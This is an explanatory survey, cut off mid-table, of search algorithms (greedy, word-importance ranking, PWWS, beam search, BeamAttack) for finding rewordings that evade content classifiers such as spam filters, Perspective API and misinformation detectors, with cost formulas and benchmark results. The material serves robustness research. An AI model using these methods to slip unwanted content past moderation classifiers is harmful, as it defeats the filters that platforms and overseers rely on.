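# Search strategies for generating adversarial test inputs against content classifiers

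## Finding inputs that a content classifier misjudges

A content classifier is a program that labels a text as acceptable or as a kind of unwanted material, such as spam, insults, threats or misleading claims. Mail services, comment sections and AI companies use classifiers because people write far more than moderators could read. Every classifier makes mistakes, and a writer can exploit some of them by rewording a blocked message so that it passes but still means the same to a human reader. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have written algorithms that search for such rewordings, usually to find out how easily a classifier fails and then to repair it. An altered text that keeps its meaning but gets the wrong label is an *adversarial example*. The classifier under test is the *target classifier* (many papers say "victim model").

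### Scores, thresholds and verdicts

A content classifier's yes-or-no verdict usually depends on a *score*, the probability between 0 and 1 that the classifier assigns to a class. Whoever runs the classifier picks a *threshold*, the score at which an input starts to count as unwanted. OpenAI's *Moderation* is the guide to a free classifier that developers can build into their own products. For each input, this classifier returns a score and a true-or-false flag for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or violence, and one overall flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not.

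Researchers have relied most on Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to score the toxicity of comments. It will stay in service until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They argue that the score does not measure how common toxic text is, how bad a given text is, or how many annotators would agree, so a score of 0.80 does not mean there is a four-in-five chance that a reader would object. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, and researchers chose a threshold for each study, often without reporting it.

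A classifier's score for the same text can also change over time. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 rescoring of a standard set of test prompts with a later version of Jigsaw's API, in which about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a changelog. OpenAI warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades its model. So an adversarial example shows an error only in the version tested and at the threshold used, and a model update can make the same rewording start or stop working.

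### Rewording after a rejection

Developers usually report a classifier's quality as its accuracy on a fixed test set, a collection of labelled texts that they kept out of training. Outside researchers have often done much the same. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 evaluated Perspective, and evaluations of that kind measure agreement with a benchmark's labels. These measurements are a reasonable guide to how a classifier will handle new texts that resemble the test texts, but a poor guide to how it will handle texts from people who see a rejection and try again.

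Some sites invite commenters to revise comments that a classifier has flagged. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, part of the manual for a comment system that news organisations use, describes a default threshold of 0.8 on Perspective's score. If a comment scores above that, its author gets a warning and a chance to edit it. The site posts the new version if it scores below 0.8 and sends it to a moderator if not. Presumably most people who edit their comments calm down a little, as the designers hoped. But an edited comment can also pass if it keeps the insult and loses only the words to which the classifier reacts.

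*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) measured how much worse a spam filter performs when a spammer alters messages to evade it. The researchers trained a naive Bayes filter, which in effect adds up a separate weight for each word, on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. On unaltered mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones, an accuracy of about 97%. A simulated spammer then changed up to 20 words in each message. The filter missed all 481 spam messages when the spammer added innocent-looking words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. Accuracy in the added-words case would still have been 83%, because most of the mail was legitimate and the filter still delivered it.

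This was close to a worst case, because the filter was simple and the spammer knew every weight in it. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that predicted and allowed for such a spammer's changes, and it missed only 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. But when both sides kept adapting in the added-words case, the filter's performance alternated endlessly between two values under the heaviest penalty for blocking legitimate mail. Words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and once they had disappeared from spam the filter treated them as innocent again. The benchmark EvoHarmBench draws a related contrast between static and adaptive testing.

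### From spam filters to neural networks

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) thought it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows everything about the filter. Their spammer can only send messages to a test account behind the filter and see which ones arrive. The method needs one legitimate email that passes and one spam email that does not. It makes the legitimate email more like the spam by undoing one difference at a time or replacing two differences with a single new one, and it keeps each change only if the message still passes. For filters that add up word weights, Lowd and Meek proved that the final message differs from the original spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass the filter.

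In practice it did better than that. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and in over half the runs the searcher came within 17% of the optimum, typically by changing between 10 and 34 words. But it needed many test messages, with medians from 9,000 to 261,000 depending on the filter and the list of available words. Those medians exclude the runs (16% against one filter, 28% against the other) in which the searcher swapped words in the body of the email without finding any that affected the verdict.

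In filters of this type, each word contributes a fixed amount to the score, so Dalvi's simulated spammer could add words in order of how strongly each one counted as evidence of legitimate mail. Neural networks process words in context, so the effect of one change can depend on which changes the searcher has already made, and any fixed ranking of words may be wrong.

Attacks on neural text classifiers began to multiply around 2017. One of them changed "perfect performance by the actor" to "spotless performance by the actor", and a sentiment classifier went from 99% confident that the review was positive to almost completely confident that it was negative. According to *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, such attacks have become easier to carry out or more dangerous because ready-made software now packages them and because developers build on a few standard architectures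 and shared pretrained models, which makes classifiers more alike.

Developers run these searches on their own classifiers and can reuse the results as training data. Auditors run them on classifiers that somebody else operates. Academic researchers use them to compare classifiers or the search methods themselves. Spammers can run them too. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that solving a spammer's problem may look counterproductive, but argued that nobody can fix a weakness without first learning of it.

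### The four parts of an attack

For a while, each new attack came with its own code, test texts and target classifier, which made it hard to see why one did better than another. To make comparison easier, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) built *TextAttack*, a Python framework that splits every attack into the same four parts.

The *goal function* checks whether the classifier's output counts as a success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, point out that the two are equivalent when there are only two classes, such as spam and not spam. The *transformation* proposes edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym from a thesaurus. The *constraints* are tests that an edited text must pass to count as a valid variant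 of the original, such as a cap on the number of changed words, a grammar check, or a minimum similarity between numerical representations of the two sentences. These tests substitute for a human judgement that the meaning is unchanged, and they can be wrong. The *search method* uses the classifier's outputs to choose which of the proposed edits to try.

Morris and colleagues rebuilt sixteen published attacks from these parts. Four of them illustrate the range, and all four aim to make the classifier output a wrong class. Several use a word embedding, which represents words as points in space, with words of similar use close together.

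| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (2017) | Word swap, chosen by gradient | Embedding similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |
| DeepWordBug (2018) | Insert, delete, swap or substitute a character | Edit distance | Greedy, by word importance |
| Alzantot and colleagues (2018) | Near-synonym from an embedding | Share of words changed, fluency under a language model, embedding distance | Genetic algorithm |
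| TextFooler (2019) | Near-synonym from an embedding | Embedding distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |

Greedy search commits to the best edit it has found so far, beam search keeps several partly edited texts, and a genetic algorithm recombines texts from a population. Half of the sixteen attacks use greedy search and edit words in order of importance, and only HotFlip uses beam search.

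Dividing attacks into parts also exposes a common flaw in the literature, which is the direct comparison of attacks that have different constraints. TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues draw on the same kind of substitute but impose different constraints, yet the original TextFooler paper compared their results directly. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) criticises this practice. A looser constraint leaves more candidate texts, which gives any search method more chances to succeed. If an attack changes both its constraints and its search method and then succeeds more often, nobody can tell which change was responsible. For this reason, TextAttack, whose documentation now lists 24 attacks, advises against comparing them as supplied.

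### What the searcher can see

A search method can only use the information that the target classifier gives out, and there are large differences in how much that is.

A developer who has the model's parameters can compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change to the numerical form of each word would affect the classifier's error. One backward pass through the network yields an estimate for every possible substitution, which takes very little compute. Roth and colleagues explain that these estimates assume the error changes in a nearly straight line around the original text and all other words stay fixed, but swapping a whole word is not a tiny change.

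A searcher without access to the classifier's parameters can still submit an edited text and read its score. Each submission, called a *query*, gives the exact score for that text alone, so scoring a hundred candidate edits takes a hundred queries. Yoo and colleagues rank candidates by one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For a spam message, the variant with the lowest spam score ranks highest.

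*Label-only access* is the least informative case because the searcher sees only the verdict, not the score. An edit that takes a spam score from 0.90 to 0.55 then looks the same as an edit that does nothing, because the filter blocks the message either way. Lowd and Meek therefore started from a message that already passed, so that each query would at least show whether a step back towards the spam had gone too far. Papers often call gradient access "white-box" and the other two kinds "black-box", and use "hard-label" for label-only access.

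Access to a classifier depends as much on a person's role as on the classifier itself. In Coral's comment system, moderators see a toxicity probability next to a flagged comment, while the commenter sees only a warning. A customer of OpenAI's moderation service gets scores for all categories, but a user of that customer's app may learn only that a post did not go through. Results obtained with gradients therefore show what a classifier's owner could find, which may be much more than an outsider could.

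### Counting successes and queries

The usual measure of a search is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempted texts for which it finds an adversarial example. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a run on 200 texts. The search skipped 43 of them because the target classifier already got them wrong without any editing. It attempted the other 157 and succeeded on 128, for a success rate of 81.5%. Dividing by all 200 texts would have given 64%. A second measure, *accuracy under attack*, is the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right after the search. In this run it was 29 of 200, or 14.5%, down from 78.5% on the unedited texts.

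The other standard measure is the average number of queries per text. Yoo and colleagues use it as a proxy for running time, but for an outsider it can matter more than running time, since a service may charge for queries, limit them or detect an unusual number of them. In the worked example the average was 32.7. The documentation attributes this figure to "the 157 successful attacks", but only 128 succeeded, so it is unclear whether the average includes failed searches. Those can take more queries, because they may continue until they run out of options. Implementation also affects running time. Search methods often produce the same text more than once, and TextAttack stores the classifier's earlier outputs. Morris and colleagues report that this alone made the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues five times as fast.

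### The size of the search space

All this economy would be unnecessary if the searcher could try everything. The *search space* is the set of texts that the transformations can produce and the constraints allow. Suppose a text has W words and each word has T possible substitutes. Every word then has T + 1 options, counting the option of leaving it alone, and the options multiply across the text. One of the combinations is the unedited original, so Yoo and colleagues put the number of variants at

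(T + 1)^W − 1.

For a short paragraph of 50 words with 20 substitutes each, that is 21^50 − 1, or about 10^66.

Even a tight cap on the number of edits leaves too many candidates to test them all. If at most five of the 50 words may change, there are C(50, k) ways to choose which k words to edit and 20^k ways to fill them, and the sum over k from 1 to 5 is about 7 × 10^12. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. At that rate, testing every candidate for one paragraph would take about 37 years. Further constraints rule out many candidates, and checking a text against them requires no queries, but a program would still have to generate and check seven trillion texts.

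Every practical method searches only a tiny part of the space of possible texts and uses a rule of thumb to choose that part. A successful search produces a text that anyone can inspect. Because the rule of thumb carries no guarantee, an adversarial example may still exist elsewhere when a search fails.

### An advert with three editable words

A small invented example helps show how the search methods differ. A spam filter gives an unwanted advert a spam score of 0.90 and flags anything at 0.50 or above, so the goal function is a score below 0.50. The transformation can replace three of the advert's words, A, B and C, each with one possible substitute. The constraint allows at most two edits, assuming that the advert's pitch is still clear after two word changes but not after three. The formula gives 2^3 − 1 = 7 variants, and the constraint rules out the one with all three edits, leaving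 six.

| Words replaced | Spam score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 |
| A and B | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.65 |
| B and C | 0.40 |

The table shows every score at once, but a searcher with access to scores sees a row only after querying it, and uses the rows already seen to choose the next one.

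## Greedy search and word importance ranking

Greedy search is the simplest way to decide which variants of a text to query. A program tries every allowed edit to the current text, keeps the edit that helps most, and starts again from the result. It never returns to an edit that it passed over. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, a run goes like this:

1. The program makes every variant that differs from the current text by one edit, discards those that break a constraint, and queries the rest.
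2. It keeps the variant with the lowest score for the unwanted class. If that variant gets past the classifier, the search has succeeded.
3. Otherwise the kept variant becomes the current text, and the program goes back to step 1. It may edit each word only once, so the search fails when it runs out of words or reaches a cap on the number of edits.

For the advert with three editable words, the first round takes three queries. Replacing A gives a score of 0.70, B gives 0.80 and C gives 0.85, so the program keeps the replacement of A. In the second round, it also replaces B (0.62) or C (0.65), and keeps the replacement of B. The program has now made its two allowed edits and the score is still above 0.50, so the search fails after five queries. The only permitted variant it never queried replaces B and C, which scores 0.40 and would have passed. To reach that variant, the program would have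 had to start by replacing B or C, both of which lowered the score less than replacing A did.

### The cost of trying everything

With W words and T substitutes for each, the first round takes up to WT queries. The second takes (W − 1)T, because one word is now fixed, and so on. After k edits the total is

T × [W + (W − 1) + … + (W − k + 1)] = T × [kW − k(k − 1)/2].

For 50 words (W) with 20 substitutes each (T), five edits take 1,000 + 980 + 960 + 940 + 920 = 4,800 queries. If the search continues until it has edited every word, the total is TW(W + 1)/2, or 25,500. Yoo and colleagues give this as O(W²T), which describes how fast the number of queries grows and ignores constant factors, here roughly one half. Doubling the number of words therefore roughly quadruples the number of queries in the worst case. With a cap of five edits, the number only about doubles, and a text of 100 words would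 take up to 9,800 queries.

Most of these queries go to words that have little effect on the verdict. A form of greedy search that uses fewer queries first estimates how much each word matters, usually with one query per word, and then edits the words in that order. For each word, it tries all the substitutes and keeps the best one. Five edits now take 50 queries for the ranking and 5 × 20 for the substitutes, 150 in all. Editing every word would take W + WT queries, or 1,050, so the number of queries is O(WT) and grows in proportion to the length of the text. The drawback is that the program ranks the words only once, on the unedited text, even though an early edit may change how much the other words matter.

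### Ranking by an unknown word: DeepWordBug

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an early attack of this kind designed for services such as Perspective API that the public can query but not inspect. To rank words without trying every possible replacement, DeepWordBug replaces each word in turn with the "unknown" token, a placeholder that a word-level classifier uses for any word missing from its dictionary. A word's importance is the original score minus the score with the placeholder.

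This suits DeepWordBug particularly well because its edits are misspellings, and a word-level classifier treats most misspelled words as unknown. The ranking query therefore closely approximates the effect of the edit. The program can then misspell the top-ranked words, up to a limit on changed characters, without querying the classifier again, so it needs only about one query per word. Many newer classifiers split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces that are in their vocabulary, so for them the placeholder predicts the effect of a misspelling less accurately.

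Gao and colleagues also tried scores based on parts of the text. For the word "free" in "claim your free gift today", the *temporal head score* is the classifier's score for "claim your free" minus its score for "claim your", and the *temporal tail score* is the score for "free gift today" minus the score for "gift today". The head score leaves out the text after the word and the tail score leaves out the text before it, so a *combined score* adds the two, with an adjustable weight on the tail. On a set of spam and legitimate emails, with up to 30 character edits per email, one classifier's accuracy fell from 96.4% to between 25.8% and 56.3%, depending on the score used to choose words. It fell to 67.8% when the program chose words at random.

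### Ranking by deletion: TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that deletes each word in turn and measures the word's importance by how far the original class's score falls. If a deletion changes the predicted class, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's score. This can change the order of the words when there are three or more classes. With only two classes, the rise equals the fall, so the word's importance doubles but the order stays the same.

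The program drops function words such as "the" from the list and goes through the rest in order. For each word, it takes up to 50 near-synonyms and removes those that fail its constraints on part of speech and sentence similarity. If any of the remaining substitutes change the verdict, the program picks the one among them that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original, even if another would lower the score further, and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the score most, or leaves the word alone if none lowers it, and moves on to the next word.

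Against BERT, a widely used pretrained neural network, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words. The longer reviews had nearly eleven times as many words but took only about seven times as many queries. A full greedy search with 20 substitutes per word could need 4,300 queries for its first edit to a 215-word review. The ranking also accounted for much of the attack's effect, at least with the number of edits held fixed. When Jin and colleagues edited the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews was 68.3% instead of 11.5%.

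### Ranking by weighted saliency: PWWS

Deleting a word shows how much the classifier relies on it. But the searcher has to replace the word, and an important word may have no synonym that the classifier treats differently. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, therefore combined two measurements in a method known as PWWS. The first is the word's *saliency* S, the fall in the original class's probability when the unknown token replaces the word. The second is ΔP, the fall that the word's best available substitute produces. PWWS ranks word i by

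H(i) = softmax(S)(i) × ΔP(i), where softmax(S)(i) = e^S(i) / Σ e^S(j).

The sum runs over all the words, so the softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. The program then works down the list, replacing each word with the substitute it already found to be best, until the verdict changes.

The softmax reduces the influence of saliency on the ranking. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.40 and a best substitute worth 0.10, while another has a saliency of 0.10 and a best substitute worth 0.15. The first word's weight is only e^0.3, or about 1.35, times the second's, which is too little to make up for its weaker substitute, so PWWS edits the second word first. Yoo and colleagues summarise the method as multiplying the two measurements, but plain multiplication would give the first word 0.040 and the second 0.015, reversing the order.

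PWWS also costs more than the other rankings, because it tries every substitute for every word before making its first edit.

| Search | Queries for k edits | 5 edits | All 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | T × [kW − k(k − 1)/2] | 4,800 | 25,500 |
| Ranked by deletion or unknown token | W + kT | 150 | 1,050 |
| PWWS | W + WT + k | 1,055 | 1,100 |

PWWS and the lower-query rankings are both O(WT), but PWWS takes seven times as many queries for five edits. However, it can need fewer edits. In Ren and colleagues' test on one film-review classifier, PWWS replaced 3.8% of the words and ranking by saliency alone replaced 14.4%, yet PWWS lowered the classifier's accuracy more.

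A developer who has the model's parameters can skip the ranking queries and order the words by the size of their gradients. Roth and colleagues point out that the size alone does not show which substitute would help, so the program still has to test the substitutes. With any ranking, the search saves queries but usually succeeds less often. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, ranked searches kept over 60% of the success rate of beam and population-based searches with far fewer queries.

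### Ranked search on the advert

With one substitute per word, as in the advert, ranking saves no queries. Ranking the words takes three queries and editing them takes two, the same total as full greedy search. The outcome depends on the order. If deleting A has the largest effect, the program edits A first and fails. If deletion ranks B and C ahead of A, the program replaces B, then C, and reaches 0.40. Ranking can therefore succeed where full greedy search fails, because the effect of deleting a word can differ from the effect of replacing it.

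PWWS would fail on the advert regardless of the word saliencies. A's substitute lowers the score by 0.20 and C's by 0.05, so C could rank above A only if its weight were more than four times A's. The score starts at 0.90 and must stay between 0 and 1, so two saliencies can differ by at most 1, and the ratio of their weights can be at most e, or about 2.7. PWWS therefore always edits A before C, so it can't change both B and C within two edits.

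### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Under some conditions, greedy search cannot do as badly as it does on the advert. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, looked for classifiers that meet these conditions. They first proved that finding the best set of edits is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method always finds it in a manageable time as texts get longer. They then treated the search as a choice of which words to change. For a set of words S, let f(S) be the highest score for the class the searcher wants, here "not spam", when only words in S may change. Adding a word to S can never lower f, because the searcher can leave that word unchanged.

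The condition is *submodularity*, or diminishing returns: a word adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one that contains it. Formally, whenever X is part of Y and word i is outside Y,

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y).

If this holds, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose the searcher may edit m words, and let the gap be the difference between the gain from the best set of m words and what greedy search has gained so far. Adding the whole best set to the current edits would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the words' separate gains sum to at least the gap, so at least one word would close 1/m of it or more. Greedy search picks the best word available, so its next edit closes at least that much. Each edit therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap, and m edits leave at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the best gain. This bound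 is 25% for two edits and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as m grows.

The advert breaks the condition because replacing C lowers the spam score by 0.05 on its own but by 0.40 after B has been replaced. Greedy search lowers the score by 0.28 out of a possible 0.50, or 56%, which is below both the general bound of 63% and the 75% bound that would apply to two edits.

Wrongly assuming diminishing returns can make a classifier look safe. If greedy search gains 0.28 in two edits, someone making this assumption could conclude that 0.28 is at least 75% of the best gain, so the best gain is at most 0.37 and no permitted variant scores below about 0.53. This would seem to prove that the filter withstands every two-word edit, but replacing B and C gets the advert through. Even when returns do diminish, the guarantee applies only to the size of the gain and doesn't ensure that greedy search crosses the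 threshold. If the best possible gain were 0.50, the guaranteed three quarters would only lower the advert's score to 0.525, and the filter would still block it.

### Which classifiers meet the condition

Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified kinds of neural network. One is a convolutional network that applies a set of filters to short windows of words, keeps each filter's strongest response, and takes a weighted sum of these responses. The proof requires that the windows do not overlap, that no weight is negative, and that every candidate substitution raises the filters' responses. Returns diminish because the network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so once one window produces a strong response, a second window adds only the amount by which its response exceeds the first.

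Under these conditions an edit can only add evidence for the class the searcher wants. Removing evidence can have the opposite pattern. If a spam filter responds strongly to each of two words, the score hardly changes until both are replaced, because the filter still responds to the one that remains. B and C in the advert behave this way.

The other network is a recurrent one, which reads a text word by word and updates an internal state. The proof for this network requires the state to be a single number, the weights to be positive, and the update function to have a slope that never increases. The recurrent classifier in Lei and colleagues' experiments had 512 units in its internal state, and neither proof covers BERT. The theory also differs from the usual algorithm, because computing f exactly means reconsidering the substitutes for all the chosen words each time the program adds one,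 whereas ordinary greedy search keeps its earlier substitutes.

Greedy search can work well even on a classifier that doesn't meet the diminishing-returns condition. The convolutional proof leaves out the final softmax layer, which turns raw totals into probabilities and can be enough to break diminishing returns. For example, a filter might add up word weights to a total of 4, which corresponds to a spam probability of 0.98. An edit that lowers the total to 2 brings the probability to 0.88, and a second edit of the same size brings it to 0.50. The second edit lowers the probability almost four times as much as the first. Greedy search still finds the best edits because each word's contribution to the total is independent of the others. It can fail when the value of one edit depends on another.

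One remedy is to test several edits together. Lei and colleagues' attack uses gradients to select up to five words at a time, then tries combinations of their substitutes. On a set of spam and legitimate emails, with at most 20% of words changed, it succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 24.9% for greedy search one word at a time, and took less than a third as long. Joint effects may not explain the whole difference. The researchers had left some random noise on in the target classifier, and they suggest that it often hid the effect of a single word.

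### A test of greedy against exact search

Measuring how often greedy search misses an existing attack requires a problem small enough to search completely. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, ran such a test on program synthesis rather than content moderation. Their target system infers a program from a few example inputs and their desired outputs, such as full names paired with first names. An attacker alters some of the example outputs so that the system infers the wrong program.

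The researchers built tasks with a known *margin*, the number of examples on which the intended program and a rival program disagree. They compared greedy search with beam search and with an exact search that tried every combination of edits from a limited pool. At a margin of one, a single edit was enough, and all three methods succeeded on all 30 tasks. At margins of two and three, no single edit worked, but some pairs did. Exact search and beam search found a working pair in all 60 of these tasks, while greedy search found none.

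Si and Zhang attribute the failures to a plateau. The search ranks edits by how much they damage the inferred program, but the first edit of a successful pair may do no damage, because the system still infers the right program until the second edit is made. Greedy search then cannot distinguish that first edit from a useless one. Label-only access to a content classifier creates the same difficulty. Scores usually provide more information, although the advert shows that they can mislead the search.

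Si and Zhang designed the tasks to isolate this effect, so the 100% failure rate does not estimate how often greedy search misses rewordings that would pass a spam filter. The experiment supports their more general conclusion that "a failed greedy attack is weak evidence" of robustness. They consider a failed exact or beam search stronger evidence, though it still applies only to the edits available to the search. The test was also easy for beam search, which could keep 32 partly edited sets of examples and never had to discard one, because there were only 18 or 21 possible first edits.

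## Beam search

Beam search reduces the main weakness of greedy search by keeping several partly edited texts at each step instead of one. Bruce Lowerre described the method in a 1976 thesis on speech recognition, and language models often use it to choose their words. The number of texts that the program keeps is the *beam width*, written b. A run goes like this:

1. The program takes every text it has kept (at the start, only the original) and makes every variant that differs from it by one more edit. It discards variants that break a constraint and queries the rest.
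2. If a variant gets past the classifier, the search has succeeded.
3. Otherwise, the program keeps the b variants with the lowest scores for the unwanted class and goes back to step 1. The search fails when none of the kept texts has an allowed edit left.

With a beam width of b = 1, beam search is the same as greedy search. With a larger b, the search ranks all the variants together, so the ones it keeps may come from different parents or all from the same one.

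On the advert with three editable words, a beam of two finds the rewording that greedy search missed. The first step takes three queries, and the program keeps the texts with A replaced (0.70) and B replaced (0.80). In the second step, it replaces one more word in each. Starting from A, it gets A and B (0.62) and A and C (0.65). Starting from B, it gets A and B again, which it has already queried, and B and C, which scores 0.40 and passes. The search takes six distinct queries in total, one more than greedy search.

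There are also six permitted variants, so beam search takes as much work here as trying them all. It was also certain to find the answer, because any two of the three words must include B or C. With a longer text, beam search takes less work than trying every variant, but it can miss the answer.

### The cost of a wider beam

The first step costs the same for any beam width because there is only one text to expand. Each later step expands b texts. With W words, T substitutes for each and k edits, the total is at most

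T × [W + b × ((W − 1) + … + (W − k + 1))].

For a 50-word input with 20 substitutes per word and a beam of eight, the first edit takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 queries. The second takes 8 × 49 × 20 = 7,840, and the next three take 7,680, 7,520 and 7,360. Five edits therefore need up to 31,400 queries, about 6.5 times the 4,800 for greedy search.

This figure counts a text twice if the program reaches it from two different parents, but removing such duplicates saves very little. Two kept texts can share at most one child, the text that combines all their edits. Eight texts form 28 pairs, so each step after the first produces at most 28 duplicates. That is at most 112 over the whole search, and constraints can save far more.

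Without a cap on edits, the number of classifier queries grows with the square of the text's length, as in greedy search, and in proportion to the beam width. Yoo and colleagues write this as O(bW²T). Many attacks avoid the quadratic growth by ranking the words first, then trying substitutes for one word at a time in each of the kept texts.

| Search | Queries for 5 edits | Queries for all 50 words |
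|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 4,800 | 25,500 |
| Full beam, b = 8 | 31,400 | 197,000 |
| Ranked greedy | 150 | 1,050 |
| Ranked beam, b = 8 | 710 | 7,910 |

### The gain from a wider beam

Yoo and colleagues ran 15 comparisons of beam search and greedy search on models that judge sentiment or whether one sentence implies another, holding the transformation and constraints fixed within each comparison. A beam of eight had a higher success rate every time, but only by 2.1 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 6.4. The largest gain was on short film reviews classified by BERT, where the success rate rose from 59.4% to 65.8% and the average number of queries from 69 to 303. On longer business reviews with the same kind of substitutes, the success rate rose from 63.2% to 67.3% and the average number of queries from 1,480 to 9,674. Beam search also changed a smaller share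 of the words.

On those business reviews, a beam of eight still missed some adversarial examples, since a population-based method succeeded 74.9% of the time with the same transformation and constraints. The small gains therefore don't show that greedy search was already finding nearly everything, although Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models like BERT may come close to meeting the diminishing-returns condition, under which greedy search does well.

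The choice of substitute words can matter more than the beam width. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) combines a ranked beam search with near-synonyms from two sources, a word embedding and BERT's predictions for a hidden word. On film reviews classified by BERT, widening the beam from one to ten raised the success rate from 89.0% to 92.6% and the number of queries from 101 to 516. In a separate test, which apparently used a beam of one, adding BERT's suggestions to those from the embedding raised the success rate from 89.0% to 95.3% with only 140 queries. Some of this gain comes from the larger search space.

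### How a beam fails

A beam can fill up with nearly identical texts. Suppose word A in the advert had a second substitute that scored 0.72. A beam of two would keep both replacements of A, drop those of B and C, and then fail as greedy search does. This is a real risk with 20 near-synonyms for each word, since several may affect the classifier in much the same way. Keeping only one candidate for each edited word would retain the replacement of B in the advert, but in another text it could discard a better substitute for the same word.

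The search can also discard a text that would have succeeded with further edits. If the advert had two more editable words, and replacing either one lowered the score to 0.75, both resulting texts would rank ahead of B. A beam of two or three would drop B and C and never query the pair that works. A beam of four would find it, but the searcher can't know in advance how wide the beam must be.

In Si and Zhang's test, the beam was wide enough to keep every first edit. But a 50-word text with 20 substitutes per word has 1,000 possible first edits, and a beam of eight discards over 99% of them. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) attributes premature pruning in text attacks to filters that judge similarity of meaning by a fixed rule, and adds that a program may then have to generate candidates again if it needs an alternative later. The advert shows that ranking by the classifier's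 score can cause the same problem without such a filter.

Zhu and colleagues changed the pruning step so that it ranks the survivors of the previous round together with their edited versions. A text can pass through a round unedited if every available substitute makes it worse, which reduces needless edits. This does not bring back texts that the program has already dropped. Another possible remedy is to rank texts by a learned prediction of where further edits will lead instead of by their current scores.

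### BeamAttack

A team from the University of Zurich built a second attack, also named BeamAttack, for the 2024 competition InCrediblAE. The organisers gave participants misinformation classifiers and texts to alter with small modifications (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). Participants could see the classifiers' scores and make unlimited queries.

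Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024) describe the second BeamAttack in *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*. Zhu and colleagues had used beam search with scores alone a year earlier. The Zurich team knew of HotFlip, which guides its beam with gradient estimates, but believed that nobody had yet used only scores. Their 2025 follow-up credits Zhu and colleagues.

The Zurich attack usually ranks the words much as DeepWordBug does, by hiding each one in turn, and then goes through them in that order. For each word, RoBERTa, a neural network similar to BERT, generates replacements that fit the surrounding text. The program tries a set number of these in each text it has kept, and it can also delete the word or leave it unchanged. It then keeps the texts that most lower the original class's probability and raise the other class's.

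The search continues until it has found several texts, usually ten, that change the classifier's verdict. It then returns the one that an automatic measure rates closest in meaning to the original. The classifier's output alone decides which texts survive each round, so meaning affects only the final choice.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) compares BeamAttack with BERT-ATTACK, a ranked greedy search that takes its substitutes from BERT. The team reports that it came second in the competition. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets, for an ordinary BERT classifier and for a RoBERTa classifier that the organisers had trained to resist attacks.

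| Texts | BERT-ATTACK on BERT | BeamAttack on BERT | BERT-ATTACK on RoBERTa | BeamAttack on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 96% (648) | 100% (4,328) | 67% (1,782) | 100% (4,597) |
| Propaganda passages | 70% (80) | 98% (1,373) | 32% (118) | 97% (10,287) |
| Factual claims | 77% (147) | 100% (1,391) | 79% (164) | 100% (499) |
| Rumour threads | 44% (774) | 80% (10,619) | 41% (952) | 87% (15,458) |
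| COVID-19 posts | 74% (162) | 98% (2,629) | 68% (198) | 100% (6,491) |

BeamAttack succeeded more often in every row, but usually needed many times more queries. Across all the texts and three classifiers, it succeeded 97.16% of the time, although the figure in the paper's abstract is over 99%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the beam, because BeamAttack also gets its substitutes from a different source and can delete words. Based on Fazla and colleagues' counts, about 36% of its successes changed only one word. A program that tried single edits with the same substitutes would have found those without keeping several texts at once.

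Fazla and colleagues also varied the beam width on 30 propaganda passages, using the hardened RoBERTa classifier. They raised the number of substitutes per word along with the width.

| Beam width and substitutes per word | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
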